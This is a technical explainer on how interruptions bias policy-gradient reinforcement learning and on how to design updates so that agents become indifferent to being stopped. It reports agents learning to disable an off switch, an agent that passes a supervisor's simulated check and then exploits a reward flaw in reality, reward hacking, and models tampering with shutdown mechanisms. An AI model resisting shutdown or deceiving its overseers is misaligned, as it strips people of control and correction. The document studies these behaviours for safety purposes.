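# Keeping policy-gradient training from teaching an agent to avoid or seek interruption

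## How an interruption enters a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Robots, game-playing programs and large language models all learn at least partly this way.

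People sometimes have to step in during training. An operator might halt a robot that is about to hit a shelf, or a monitor might kill a coding run that has started deleting files. An interruption is an outside event that ends an episode or replaces the agent's actions, and that the designer does not count as part of the task. The learning algorithm usually cannot distinguish it from other events. Because the agent doesn't receive the reward that would have followed the stop, the actions that led up to it look bad, and training makes them rarer. Over enough episodes, the agent can learn to avoid or disable its off switch, even though the reward function has no term for the switch.

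An agent can also have an incentive to seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, describes the general case. If shutdown means a return of zero, an agent gains by either preventing shutdown or causing it, unless the reward it expects from carrying on is exactly zero. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's theory of safe interruptibility (2016) addresses this problem for methods that learn the values of actions. Policy-gradient methods need a separate account because they adjust behaviour directly.

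### From rewards to a gradient

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, typically the weights of a neural network. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, possibly discounted, so that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Policy-gradient methods change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. They can't compute that direction exactly, since they don't know the rules of the environment, so they estimate it from sampled episodes, averaging over the $N$ steps that these contain:

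$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \bigl(R_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in the weights that makes the action $a_t$ more likely. The bracketed term next to it sets the size and direction of the update, so the action becomes more probable if the return $R_t$ exceeds the baseline $b(s_t)$ and less probable if the return falls below it. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the estimate and can greatly reduce its variance, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes in its account of REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind. Action probabilities always sum to one, so the log-probability gradient averages to zero, provided that the policy itself chooses the actions. Multiplying the gradient by a number that does not depend on the action leaves that average at zero.

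The natural baseline is the average return from the state. Actor-critic methods learn this baseline by training a critic alongside the policy network (the actor). *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the critic as a separate value network fitted to sampled returns. The critic's output $V(s)$ estimates the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

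An algorithm has to estimate the advantage, and it can trust the sampled rewards more or the critic more. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, turns that choice into a dial. It starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward just received plus the critic's value for the new state, minus its value for the old one. GAE then adds up the surprises from $t$ onward with shrinking weights, $\hat A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate values cancel and what remains is the full sampled return minus $V(s_t)$. This is noisy, but errors in the critic do not bias the gradient. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first surprise counts, which is much less noisy and correct only if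 the critic is.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses such advantages to update the policy. Plain policy-gradient methods use each batch of data for one update, while PPO takes several passes over the same batch and limits how far the policy moves. It tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes the smaller of $\rho \hat A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A$, with $\epsilon$ around 0.2, so the objective stops improving once the ratio leaves this range in the direction the advantage favors. At the start of each update, the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. Clipping therefore limits the size of a step but doesn't correct its direction if an interruption has flipped the sign of an advantage. PPO also commonly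 collects data in segments much shorter than an episode. Where a segment ends mid-episode, the algorithm adds the critic's value of the last state reached, which is known as bootstrapping.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the critic. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a language model on mathematics. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in their experiments, and a reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer. Dropping the critic saves memory because there is no value network to store, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, but it also leaves GRPO with no estimate of what a half-finished answer is worth.

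### Endings and takeovers

Training code often marks the end of every episode with the same flag, whatever caused it. A termination is part of the task, as when the robot reaches the goal or drives into the lake, and no further reward is available. A truncation, such as a time limit or a cap on tokens, comes from outside while the task could have continued. An interruption that ends the episode is like a truncation in that the agent could still have earned reward. But a time limit applies regardless of what the agent does, whereas a supervisor tends to step in at particular places and after particular actions, so the lost reward counts against those actions.

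In a takeover, the episode continues while another policy temporarily chooses the actions, and then the agent regains control. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a kill switch as either freezing the system in place or letting a human take manual control. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) formalizes takeovers. Whenever the interruption signal is on, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with some probability and its own policy otherwise.

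Langlois and Everitt (2021) give the most general version in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They add to the environment a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. They call the policy the agent has learned the "virtual" policy, and the policy that its actual actions follow the "empirical" policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the two are the same.

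Riedl and Harrison observe that switching off learning at the moment of the stop does not solve the problem if the stop also ends the trial, because the total reward for that trial is still lower.

### The switch example

The switch example is small enough that the size of the effect can be calculated by hand. It is hypothetical and does not come from an experiment.

In the start state, the agent chooses between two actions. Action D takes the direct route, which incurs a penalty of 1 and leads to a state $c$, where a supervisor ends the episode with probability 1/2. If the supervisor lets the agent continue, the last step brings a penalty of 1 and a reward of 10. Action B takes a detour that disables the supervisor's switch, with a total penalty of 4 and a reward of 10. There is no discounting.

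D earns $-1 - 1 + 10 = 8$ if it is not interrupted and $-1$ if it is stopped at $c$, for an average of 3.5. B always earns 6. If $p$ is the probability of choosing D, the expected return is $3.5p + 6(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to $p$ is $-2.5$, so training moves the agent toward the button. Without the supervisor, the expected return would be $8p + 6(1-p)$ and the gradient would be $+2$, so training would move the agent toward D.

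The sampling estimator reaches the same number. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $p$ is $1/p$ for D and $-1/(1-p)$ for B; weighting each by how often the policy picks that action gives $(3.5 - b) - (6 - b) = -2.5$, whatever the baseline $b$. For a policy that picks each action half the time, the quantities are:

| | No interruptions | Stop at $c$ with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
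| Expected return of D | 8 | 3.5 |
| Expected return of B | 6 | 6 |
| Value of the start | 7 | 4.75 |
| Advantage of D | +1 | −1.25 |
| Advantage of B | −1 | +1.25 |
| Gradient with respect to the probability of D | +2 | −2.5 |

For a stopping probability $q$, the gradient is $2 - 9q$, which changes sign at $q = 2/9$, about 22%. The gradient still favors D by 0.2 if the supervisor stops one episode in five at $c$, but favors B by 0.25 at one in four. An update is neutral if its expected effect on each action does not depend on how often interruptions occur. Here, a neutral update would have a gradient of $+2$ at every $q$.

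The estimator is working correctly, since $-2.5$ is the true gradient of the return the agent collects with the supervisor present. This value is biased only as an estimate of the gradient for the task without interruptions, and more data won't remove that bias. As Schulman and colleagues say in the GAE paper, high variance requires more samples, but bias can leave an algorithm at a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

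If the reward of 10 is removed from D's last step, the distortion reverses. D then earns $-2$ if left alone and $-1$ if stopped, so every stop raises its measured return. Something similar has happened in practice, though the early ending was part of the task rather than an interruption. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train language models on a text version of an island gridworld where every step carries a penalty of 1 and entering the water ends the episode. Models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters settled on walking toward the water. They seem to have misidentified the water as the goal, and the reward did not correct the error because entering the water quickly incurred fewer penalties than wandering for a long time.

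### Where the bias enters

In the switch example, the shift from $+2$ to $-2.5$ comes entirely from missing future reward. The last step is worth 9, but half the D episodes never reach it. The algorithm counts the missing reward as zero, which lowers D's average by 4.5.

Takeovers introduce a different error, crediting the agent for actions it did not choose. Suppose that in the same example the supervisor never ends an episode but replaces D with B half the time, at the start of the episode. If the training code logs the action the agent proposed, half of D's episodes carry B's return, so D averages 7 and the gradient shrinks from $+2$ to $+1$. If the code logs the executed action instead, a policy that picks D half the time has D logged in a quarter of episodes and B in three quarters, and the expected gradient is $b - 5$, where $b$ is the baseline. The gradient is then $-5$ with a baseline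 of zero, but $+1.5$ with a baseline equal to the average return of 6.5. The baseline now affects whether the policy learns to favor D or B, because the log-probability gradient averages to zero, canceling the baseline's effect, only over the policy's own choices.

The same choice about how to assign credit arises with safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two treatments. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the proposed action gets the credit and the critic has to learn what the filter does. The other treats the filter as part of the policy, and the gradient passes through it. Either way, many different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and return, so the gradient loses information about which proposal was closer to being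 safe. They found that this loss hurts more when the filter is part of the policy. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. That makes sense if the designer wants fewer corrections, but it would be the wrong remedy if the goal is an agent indifferent to being overridden, because it penalizes the agent for being overridden.

Little is known about how far modified actions can lead a policy gradient astray. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, designed so that the environment mostly executes the actions to which the policy gives low probability. Evolution strategies, a black-box search for the policy that earns most, exploited this inversion and reached an expected reward of 0.55. Q-learning, which learns action values, settled on the first action despite the inversion and got −0.46. REINFORCE ended with its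 probability split almost evenly between the first two actions and an expected reward of −0.54, the lowest of all the methods they ran. They left the explanation of this result to future work.

The baseline can also carry the effect of interruptions into episodes that the supervisor never touched. In the original switch example, B earns 6 with or without a supervisor, but its advantage rises from $-1$ to $+1.25$ because interruptions lower the average return at the start from 7 to 4.75. This shift cancels in expectation when training uses full returns and the agent's own actions. When $\lambda$ is below 1, however, the critic's values also stand in for future reward. Suppose the critic trains on every arrival at $c$ and counts a stopped episode as zero from there on. It learns $V(c) = 4.5$, half the true value of the last step. At $\lambda = 1$, a D episode that runs to the end has an advantage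 of $8 - 4.75 = +3.25$, and a stopped one has $-5.75$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of D at the start is $-1 + 4.5 - 4.75 = -1.25$ in every episode. This removes the noise from interruptions, but it also lowers D's advantage in episodes where the supervisor did nothing.

Last, interruptions change the mix of states in the training data. The policy gradient theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in terms of the policy's state occupancy, weights each state's contribution to the gradient by how often the policy visits that state. A supervisor who stops half the episodes at $c$ halves the weight of everything beyond $c$. If the last step involved a real choice, the agent would learn it from half as much data. If the policy is a table with one entry per state, this mostly slows learning. In a neural network, where all states share parameters, it also shifts the compromise between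 states toward those before the stop. Takeovers can instead add states, as when a human driver hands back the car on a road the policy would never have taken.

### The Off-Switch experiments

Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning algorithms on this problem in 2017. In their Off-Switch environment, the agent walks through a small warehouse grid to a goal. It receives a reward of -1 for each step and 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The short route runs through a corridor with an interruption tile, which stops the agent with probability 1/2 and holds it there until the episode ends, still with a reward of -1 per step. A button off the route disables the mechanism. A performance score that the agent never observes equals the reward on uninterrupted episodes, so an agent that leaves the button alone scores higher.

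Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps for a return of 42, and the detour by way of the button takes 12 for a return of 38. Under the environment's rules, an interrupted agent ends at −100, so the direct route averages −29 against 38 for the detour. Taking the detour therefore lowers the return by 4 without interruptions and raises the average by 67 with them. Missing reward accounts for only part of that 67-point gap, because the interrupted agent is also penalized for steps on which it can do nothing.

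One of the two algorithms was advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method, which means it learns from data its current policy produces. Several workers collect experience in parallel, and the algorithm averages their gradients into a single update. The other was Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network that learns action values. In the configuration used, Rainbow is off-policy, which means it can learn about the best policy while following another. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million steps on 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the seeds. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions and took the direct route.

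Rainbow's result depended on two details. The standard version sums rewards over several steps before using its value estimate, and those steps follow the actions the agent took. Leike and colleagues cut the sum to a single step to avoid this partly on-policy behaviour. They also had to change the code so that, on the interruption tile, Rainbow updated the value of the action the mechanism forced (up) instead of the one the agent had proposed (left). If the code had recorded the proposed action, Rainbow would have learned that "left" led nowhere. They tested a third variant, Rainbow with the on-policy Sarsa update, only in a different environment, so the 2017 paper contains no Off-Switch result for it.

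Langlois and Everitt reran a slightly modified Off-Switch with simpler algorithms and found that on-policy learning alone does not explain why agents disable the switch. As expected, Q-learning left the switch alone and evolution strategies disabled it. Sarsa, which is on-policy, disabled the switch when its learning target used the next action that really occurred, interruptions included, but left it alone when the target used an action freshly drawn from the agent's own policy. The rerun did not include REINFORCE, PPO or A2C.

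Language models have since been tested on the same grid, so far without policy-gradient training on it. In Gallego's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6, guided only by a prompt, typically took the 12-step path across the button, then switched to the 8-step path after a few rounds of reflecting on one-bit danger warnings. Çağatan and Zhao recorded a high hidden score, 41.27, for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. They used GRPO to train on four other environments, but not on Off-Switch.

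## Deciding what the policy should learn about interruptions

A2C maximized its reward by learning to press the button in the Off-Switch grid. This was a failure only by a standard outside the reward, that the agent should do its job as if the interruption did not exist. Fixing policy-gradient training requires an exact version of that standard, and the natural starting point is the one in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

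### Acting as if no interruption will come again

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying is then 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay inside, even though the person who wrote the reward considered carrying more important. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward function is correct and ask how to keep the interventions from changing the task the robot learns.

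They begin by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has an initiation function $I(h)$, which assesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the history $h$ of actions and observations calls for an interruption. It might respond to a cliff edge or to a signal from an operator's remote control. An interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ then chooses the actions, for example by backing away from the cliff or standing still. Finally, a bound $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the policy weights $\theta$) limits how often this happens. The agent's behaviour is a mixture:

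$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi$ is the base policy, the part that learning changes. The bound describes how likely the agent is to obey once someone has pressed the button, not how often someone presses it.

An agent is safely interruptible if its base policy becomes optimal for a world without interruptions, even though all its experience comes from a world with them. Orseau and Armstrong define this by comparing two interruption-free futures that continue from the history so far. The agent follows the optimal policy in one and its base policy in the other. The strong version of the definition requires the difference in value to go to zero with probability one. The weak version requires this only of the average difference over time. Either must hold for every initiation function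 and every interruption policy, with some sequence of bounds $\theta_t$ that rises to 1. MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, described the aim more simply as an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted again, however many times it has been interrupted before.

This guarantee applies in the limit of learning. Neutrality is stricter in that it constrains every update, but it does not guarantee that training ends at the best policy.

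Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that the policy they call "int-optimal" is not safely interruptible. This is the base policy that does as well as it can given that interruptions will continue, which one might argue is what the agent ought to learn. The example uses a discount factor of 0.5. In state $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_2$, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in $s_1$. In $s_2$, $a$ again gives 1 and $b$ gives 0, and an interruption forces the agent to take $b$.

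Without interruptions, the agent should always take $a$, for a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Suppose the interruption probability in $s_2$ is at least one half. The second reward then averages at most 0.5, so even if every later reward were 1, always trying to take $a$ would be worth at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75$. The true value is lower because the interruptions continue. Always taking $b$ in $s_1$ keeps the agent out of $s_2$, where interruptions happen, and is worth $0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8$. So the int-optimal policy takes $b$. Over an uninterrupted future, it would earn 0.2 less than the available 2 at every step, so it fails even the weak version.

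### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning keeps a table of action values. After each step it moves the entry for the action just taken toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers all the actions available in the next state, so it doesn't depend on which one the agent takes. Interruptions affect how often each entry is updated but not the value it approaches. In the two-state example, the entries for $s_1$ converge to 2 for $a$ and $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, whatever the interruption probability, so the agent still prefers $a$. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and learning rates and exploration follow suitable schedules.

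Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action actually taken next. If the interruption policy chose that action, its low value reduces the value estimate for the previous step. In the example, the zero reward for the forced $b$ in $s_2$ lowers the value of $a$ in $s_1$, and Sarsa settles on the int-optimal choice.

Safe Sarsa changes only the target in Sarsa's update. It draws an action $a'$ from the agent's own policy in the next state and uses $Q(s', a')$, even if the interruption policy is about to choose a different action. The forced action still updates its own entry at its own step, but it no longer affects the update for the previous action. The table then converges to the values that Sarsa would learn without interruptions, and the strong version of the definition holds again.

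Both proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with a fully dependable off switch. If the supervisor intervenes every time the agent reaches $s_2$, the agent can never take $a$ there and learn that it gives a reward of 1. The bound $\theta_t$ therefore has to approach 1 without reaching it too soon. In one schedule that works, the exploration rate falls as $c/\sqrt{n}$ and the bound rises as $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts visits to the state. The chance that the agent takes an exploratory action without being interrupted then shrinks like $1/n$, just slowly enough for it to keep trying every action. With $c' = 1$, an agent on its 10,000th visit to a state still ignores 1% of the button presses there. Another schedule replaces the square root with the logarithm of the time step, and after a million steps the agent ignores about 7%.

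That may be tolerable if the stops only save time, but it is a poor property for a switch that prevents injuries. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the bound can rise faster. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps the same requirement for multiple agents, each with its own interruption scheme. The problem extends beyond tabular methods and Q-learning, because no method can learn from experience what continuing is worth in a state where the supervisor always stops the agent.

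Orseau and Armstrong also extend their result beyond small tables, to an idealized, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. This agent satisfies the weak version with minor changes. They prove nothing about methods that adjust a policy directly, but they write that "it is unclear if all algorithms can be easily made safely interruptible" and give policy-search methods as their example, citing the paper that introduced REINFORCE. Leike and colleagues later listed policy gradient beside Sarsa as not safely interruptible, and added that a simple modification sometimes fixes on-policy methods. They meant Orseau and Armstrong's change to Sarsa's target. REINFORCE has no such target, because it uses the return that the episode actually produced.

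### The objective decides the response

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast between Sarsa and Q-learning to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt found that the objective an algorithm satisfies when it converges explains the contrast better. They call their framework, which separates the virtual policy from the empirical policy, the modified-action Markov decision process. The standard formulations of the reinforcement learning objective all lead to the same optimal behaviour when the two policies coincide, but they become different objectives when the policies differ.

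Under reward maximization, the best policy is the one that earns the most reward with overrides in place. Bellman optimality is defined by the equation behind Q-learning, which takes a maximum over next actions. The override function $P_A$ does not appear in that equation, so its solution is the optimal policy for the unmodified problem. This observation extends the 2016 result for Q-learning to almost any kind of override, including those that depend on the whole policy.

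A further family of algorithms estimates the action values of the current policy and then shifts the policy toward the best-looking actions. Here Langlois and Everitt had to choose between two generalizations. The virtual policy value assumes that the agent's own choice will go through at the next step:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q(s',a')$$

The empirical policy value draws $a'$ from $P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$ instead, so it averages over the actions actually executed. Sarsa with the virtual rule is the same algorithm as Safe Sarsa, which explains why an on-policy method could leave the switch alone in the Off-Switch rerun.

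The objectives differ in how they treat two kinds of response to overrides. An agent may steer toward states where overrides are rarer or reduce its reward less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It may also change its policy to avoid triggering an override in its current state.

| Objective | Algorithm tested | Steers around later overrides | Avoids triggering one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
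| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Another defect of the empirical policy value is that sometimes no policy satisfies it. Langlois and Everitt construct a problem in which the override replaces action 3 with a bad action, but only when the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1. While the probability is below 1, action 3 looks best, which pushes the policy toward choosing it every time. Once the probability reaches 1, the override applies and action 1 looks better than action 3, so an algorithm that optimizes this objective has no policy to converge to.

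Their main experiment, Simulation-Oversight, shows the differences. The agent first chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In reality it earns 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In simulation the same two actions earn 0 and 1. Aborting gives a reward of -3 in either setting. Before the agent acts in the real setting, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and forces the real agent to abort if the simulated one exploits the flaw.

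Langlois and Everitt trained agents with each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm produced the same policy in every run. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in the reward function, and got caught every time. The Empirical Sarsa agents chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategies agents learned the policy that earns the most reward, which was to behave well in simulation, pass the check, and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

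The results of the Off-Switch rerun are consistent with the table above. The same four algorithms were also run on Whisky-Gold, another of Leike and colleagues' environments. For both environments, the figure captions give 15 runs per algorithm, but the appendix gives 10. REINFORCE was tested only on the three-action problem with inverted preferences, over 100 runs. Its reported near-even split between two actions is an average, so individual runs may have settled on one action or the other. No policy-gradient method was tested with an off switch or a supervisor, and the objective of such a method has to be worked out from the form of its update.

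### What REINFORCE and actor-critic methods pursue

The probability of an episode is a product to which each step contributes three factors: the probability that the policy proposes an action, the probability that the override mechanism turns this proposal into the executed action, and the probability of the environment's response. REINFORCE uses the derivative of the logarithm of this product with respect to the policy's weights, so factors that don't contain those weights contribute nothing.

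If the mechanism depends only on the state and the proposed action, the weights appear only in the policy's factor. If the code also logs the proposed action, the usual REINFORCE update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the return with overrides included, so REINFORCE takes small local steps toward maximizing reward. The same holds for a stop that ends the episode. This is why the switch example gave exactly $-2.5$. Langlois and Everitt make the equivalent point that an override of this kind, combined with learning from the agent's own proposals, is an ordinary decision problem with different transition rules.

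If the code logs the executed action instead of the proposed one, the data no longer matches the policy, and the direction of the update can depend on the baseline, as the takeover example showed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that block unsafe actions, favors logging the proposed action for on-policy learning because the update then fits the policy that generated the data.

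Simulation-Oversight is a harder case because the supervisor's decision in the real setting depends on what the policy would do in simulation. The override factor therefore also depends on the policy's weights, and REINFORCE omits that factor's derivative. If the policy has separate parameters for each state, REINFORCE reinforces exploiting in the simulation, where exploiting earns 1 and completing earns 0. Nothing in the update connects this with the forced aborts in reality. As the aborts become more frequent, the real setting becomes less rewarding and the agent should move to the simulation. REINFORCE should therefore end up where Empirical Sarsa did, without finding the deceptive policy that evolution strategies found. This prediction is based on the form of the update, and nobody appears to have tested it. A network that shares parameters between states could behave differently.

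In an actor-critic method, the critic trains on returns that include the effect of every stop and takeover, so it estimates the value of the empirical policy. If the actor learns from its own proposals, the critic reduces noise in the actor's updates, and the objective is still to maximize reward. A2C's behaviour on the Off-Switch grid is consistent with this.

If the actor's update skips the steps on which someone else was in control, the objective moves close to the empirical policy value. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains drones this way with PPO. During a takeover, the drone's policy keeps proposing actions, but the drone executes a supervisor's actions instead, and the algorithm sets the drone's advantage to zero on those steps. The drone therefore gets no credit or blame for what the supervisor did. But the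 critic still trains on the returns from the supervisor's actions, so a state from which takeovers tend to turn out badly still has a low value, and training discourages the steps that lead there. So the drone is not indifferent to takeovers, which may be what the designers of a navigation system want.

Indifference requires the critic to learn something like the virtual policy value. In the switch example, we can treat the stop at $c$ as a forced action, "halt", worth 0, and the agent's own action there as "finish", worth 9. A critic with one value per action can then store separate values for the two. Safe Sarsa's target for D, the direct route, is $-1 + 9 = 8$, the return without a supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa's target averages over what happens at $c$, so it is $-1 + 4.5 = 3.5$. The detour is worth 6, so only Safe Sarsa's target favors D.

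PPO and A2C normally use a critic that estimates one value per state, with no separate value for "finish". Its value for $c$ depends on its training targets, and is 4.5 if stopped episodes count as zero and 9 if they don't. To remove the stop's effect on this value, the designer has to change those targets or choose which data the critic trains on.

An action-value critic can be unreliable for actions that are never executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises training the critic on executed actions, since otherwise it would attach outcomes to actions that never happened. But if the actor is then updated using the critic's values for its proposed actions, the critic may have no data on those actions. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this mismatch in training with safety filters: whenever the filter intervenes, the actor's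 update uses the critic's value at a point where the critic never trains. The same mismatch arises if a supervisor always stops the agent at $c$. "Finish" is never executed, so the critic has no data from which to learn its value of 9.

### Which stops to neutralize

The designer must decide which endings should get a neutral update, because a deadline and an emergency stop can produce identical records, and an algorithm cannot tell them apart from the data. A useful test is whether the designer would be pleased if the agent found a way to make the event rarer. If so, the return should include the reward lost to the event; otherwise, the update should remove the effect of that loss.

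| Event | Should the agent make it rarer? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline that belongs to the task | Yes | Termination, with the time left visible to the agent |
| Time limit that only keeps training episodes short | No | Neutralize |
| Token limit that also applies in use | Yes | Termination |
| Token limit set by training hardware | No | Neutralize |
| Crash of the training machine | No | Neutralize |
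| Crash that the agent's actions cause | Yes | Leave the cost in the return |
| Human stop or takeover | No | Neutralize, and score any harm separately |
| Scheduled stop | No, but it should prepare | Make the schedule part of the task, out of the agent's control |
| Damage to the agent | Yes | Leave the cost in the return |

The two kinds of time limit need different treatment even if both last 100 steps. A delivery robot with a real deadline should hurry, and needs to know how much time remains to do so sensibly, but a robot whose training episodes end after 100 steps only so that the next can begin should not learn to hurry. The same distinction applies to token limits for language models. If users will face the same limit, a model that runs out of tokens before it answers has failed, and neutralizing the cutoff would remove the pressure to be concise. If the limit exists only because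 of memory on the training machines, counting each cutoff as a failure teaches the model to write shorter answers for a reason unrelated to their quality.

Machine crashes that strike regardless of what the agent is doing can still affect what it learns, because a constant risk of a crash at every step works like extra discounting. At 1% per step, a reward 69 steps away loses half its weight, which favors short routes over long ones. Markgraf and colleagues note the converse, that a discount factor serves as a crude model of how long a process will last. The agent should, however, learn from crashes caused by its own actions, such as filling the disk. The training code therefore has to record why each episode ended, which a single end-of-episode flag does not do.

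Human stops motivated the theory, and they have become a practical concern for language-model agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded work sessions, refers to experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A neutral update can keep training from rewarding such behaviour, but it can't remove a reason to resist that the model has picked up elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility* that the method changes only what the agent learns after an actual interruption. An agent that foresees a shutdown and understands that it would leave its goal unmet may try to prevent even the first one.

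The definition of safe interruptibility fits scheduled stops badly. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that goes offline for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist, but it should put its work in order beforehand, and they suspect that this calls for a completely different solution. A robot trained with a fully neutral update would pick up a hot pan at 1:59, because it plans as if it would not be stopped at 2 a.m. If the robot observes the time and training treats the hour offline as an ordinary part of the task, it can learn to put the pan down first. That could also give it a reason to tamper with the schedule, so this treatment is safe only if the agent cannot change the schedule. Advance notice from a person is harder to handle, because the agent might influence whether the person gives it.

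Whisky-Gold shows what happens when an agent ignores too much. The agent walks across a grid toward gold worth 50. On the way it can drink whisky for an extra 5, but then 90% of its moves are random and it takes far longer to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update learned to walk around it. They did not run A2C, which has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the gold. In their tests, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

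The algorithms that left the off switch alone were the same ones that drank the whisky. They ignored the random moves it caused for the same reason that they ignored the stops, because both replace the agent's chosen action, and the learning target is computed as if the chosen actions were carried out. A plain policy gradient should avoid the whisky, because the wasted steps lower its return. With a neutral update that treats the random moves as a takeover, it should start to drink the whisky.

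Langlois and Everitt propose letting the designer choose, case by case, whether Q-learning records the action it proposed or the one that was executed. If it records the proposed action after the agent drinks, it treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask. For the off switch, it would still record the executed action. This works only if the override depends solely on what the policy does in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the policy's behaviour elsewhere, as in Simulation-Oversight.

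Even a well-chosen neutral update reduces the agent's reward while the supervisor is present. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyzes the same framework with causal diagrams, notes that it is generally suboptimal for an agent to ignore what it knows about the override mechanism. In the switch example, the neutral policy takes the direct route and earns 3.5 on average, although the detour would earn 6. The designer accepts this loss so that the switch works.

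### When a stop is evidence of harm

People usually have a reason for stopping a machine. If an operator keeps stopping a robot next to the same shelf, the robot is probably doing something wrong there, and a policy update that removes every effect of the stops discards that information.

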